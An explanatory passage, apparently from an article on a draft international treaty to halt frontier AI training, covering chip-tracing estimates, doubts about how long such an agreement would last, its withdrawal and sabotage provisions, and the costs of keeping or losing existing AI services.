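The forecasters estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If the world had 10 million chips, the untraced 1.5% would be 150,000, which is enough to train a frontier model by Barnett's estimate. The forecasters argue that a country relying on hidden chips would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the permitted projects would have far more computing power.

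The draft treaty might hold back superintelligence for decades, but Astral Codex Ten doubts that such an agreement would last that long. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, it notes, and the New START arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. It also warns that holding back technology has usually been a mistake, and that a long delay leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as pandemics.

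The draft treaty would require a departing country to spend 12 months helping to disable its large chip clusters, and would allow other members to sabotage its program if it then raced ahead. A government that leaves in order to race is unlikely to help disable its own chips, so the treaty would depend mainly on the threat of sabotage. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up the American lead, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

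In a training halt, users also keep their assistants, dependent companies keep their products and many employees keep their jobs, so the losses that are hardest to verify mostly disappear. Barnett recommends keeping existing services partly for that reason. But if one of the existing models is itself dangerous, the users and companies that depend on it lose their services.
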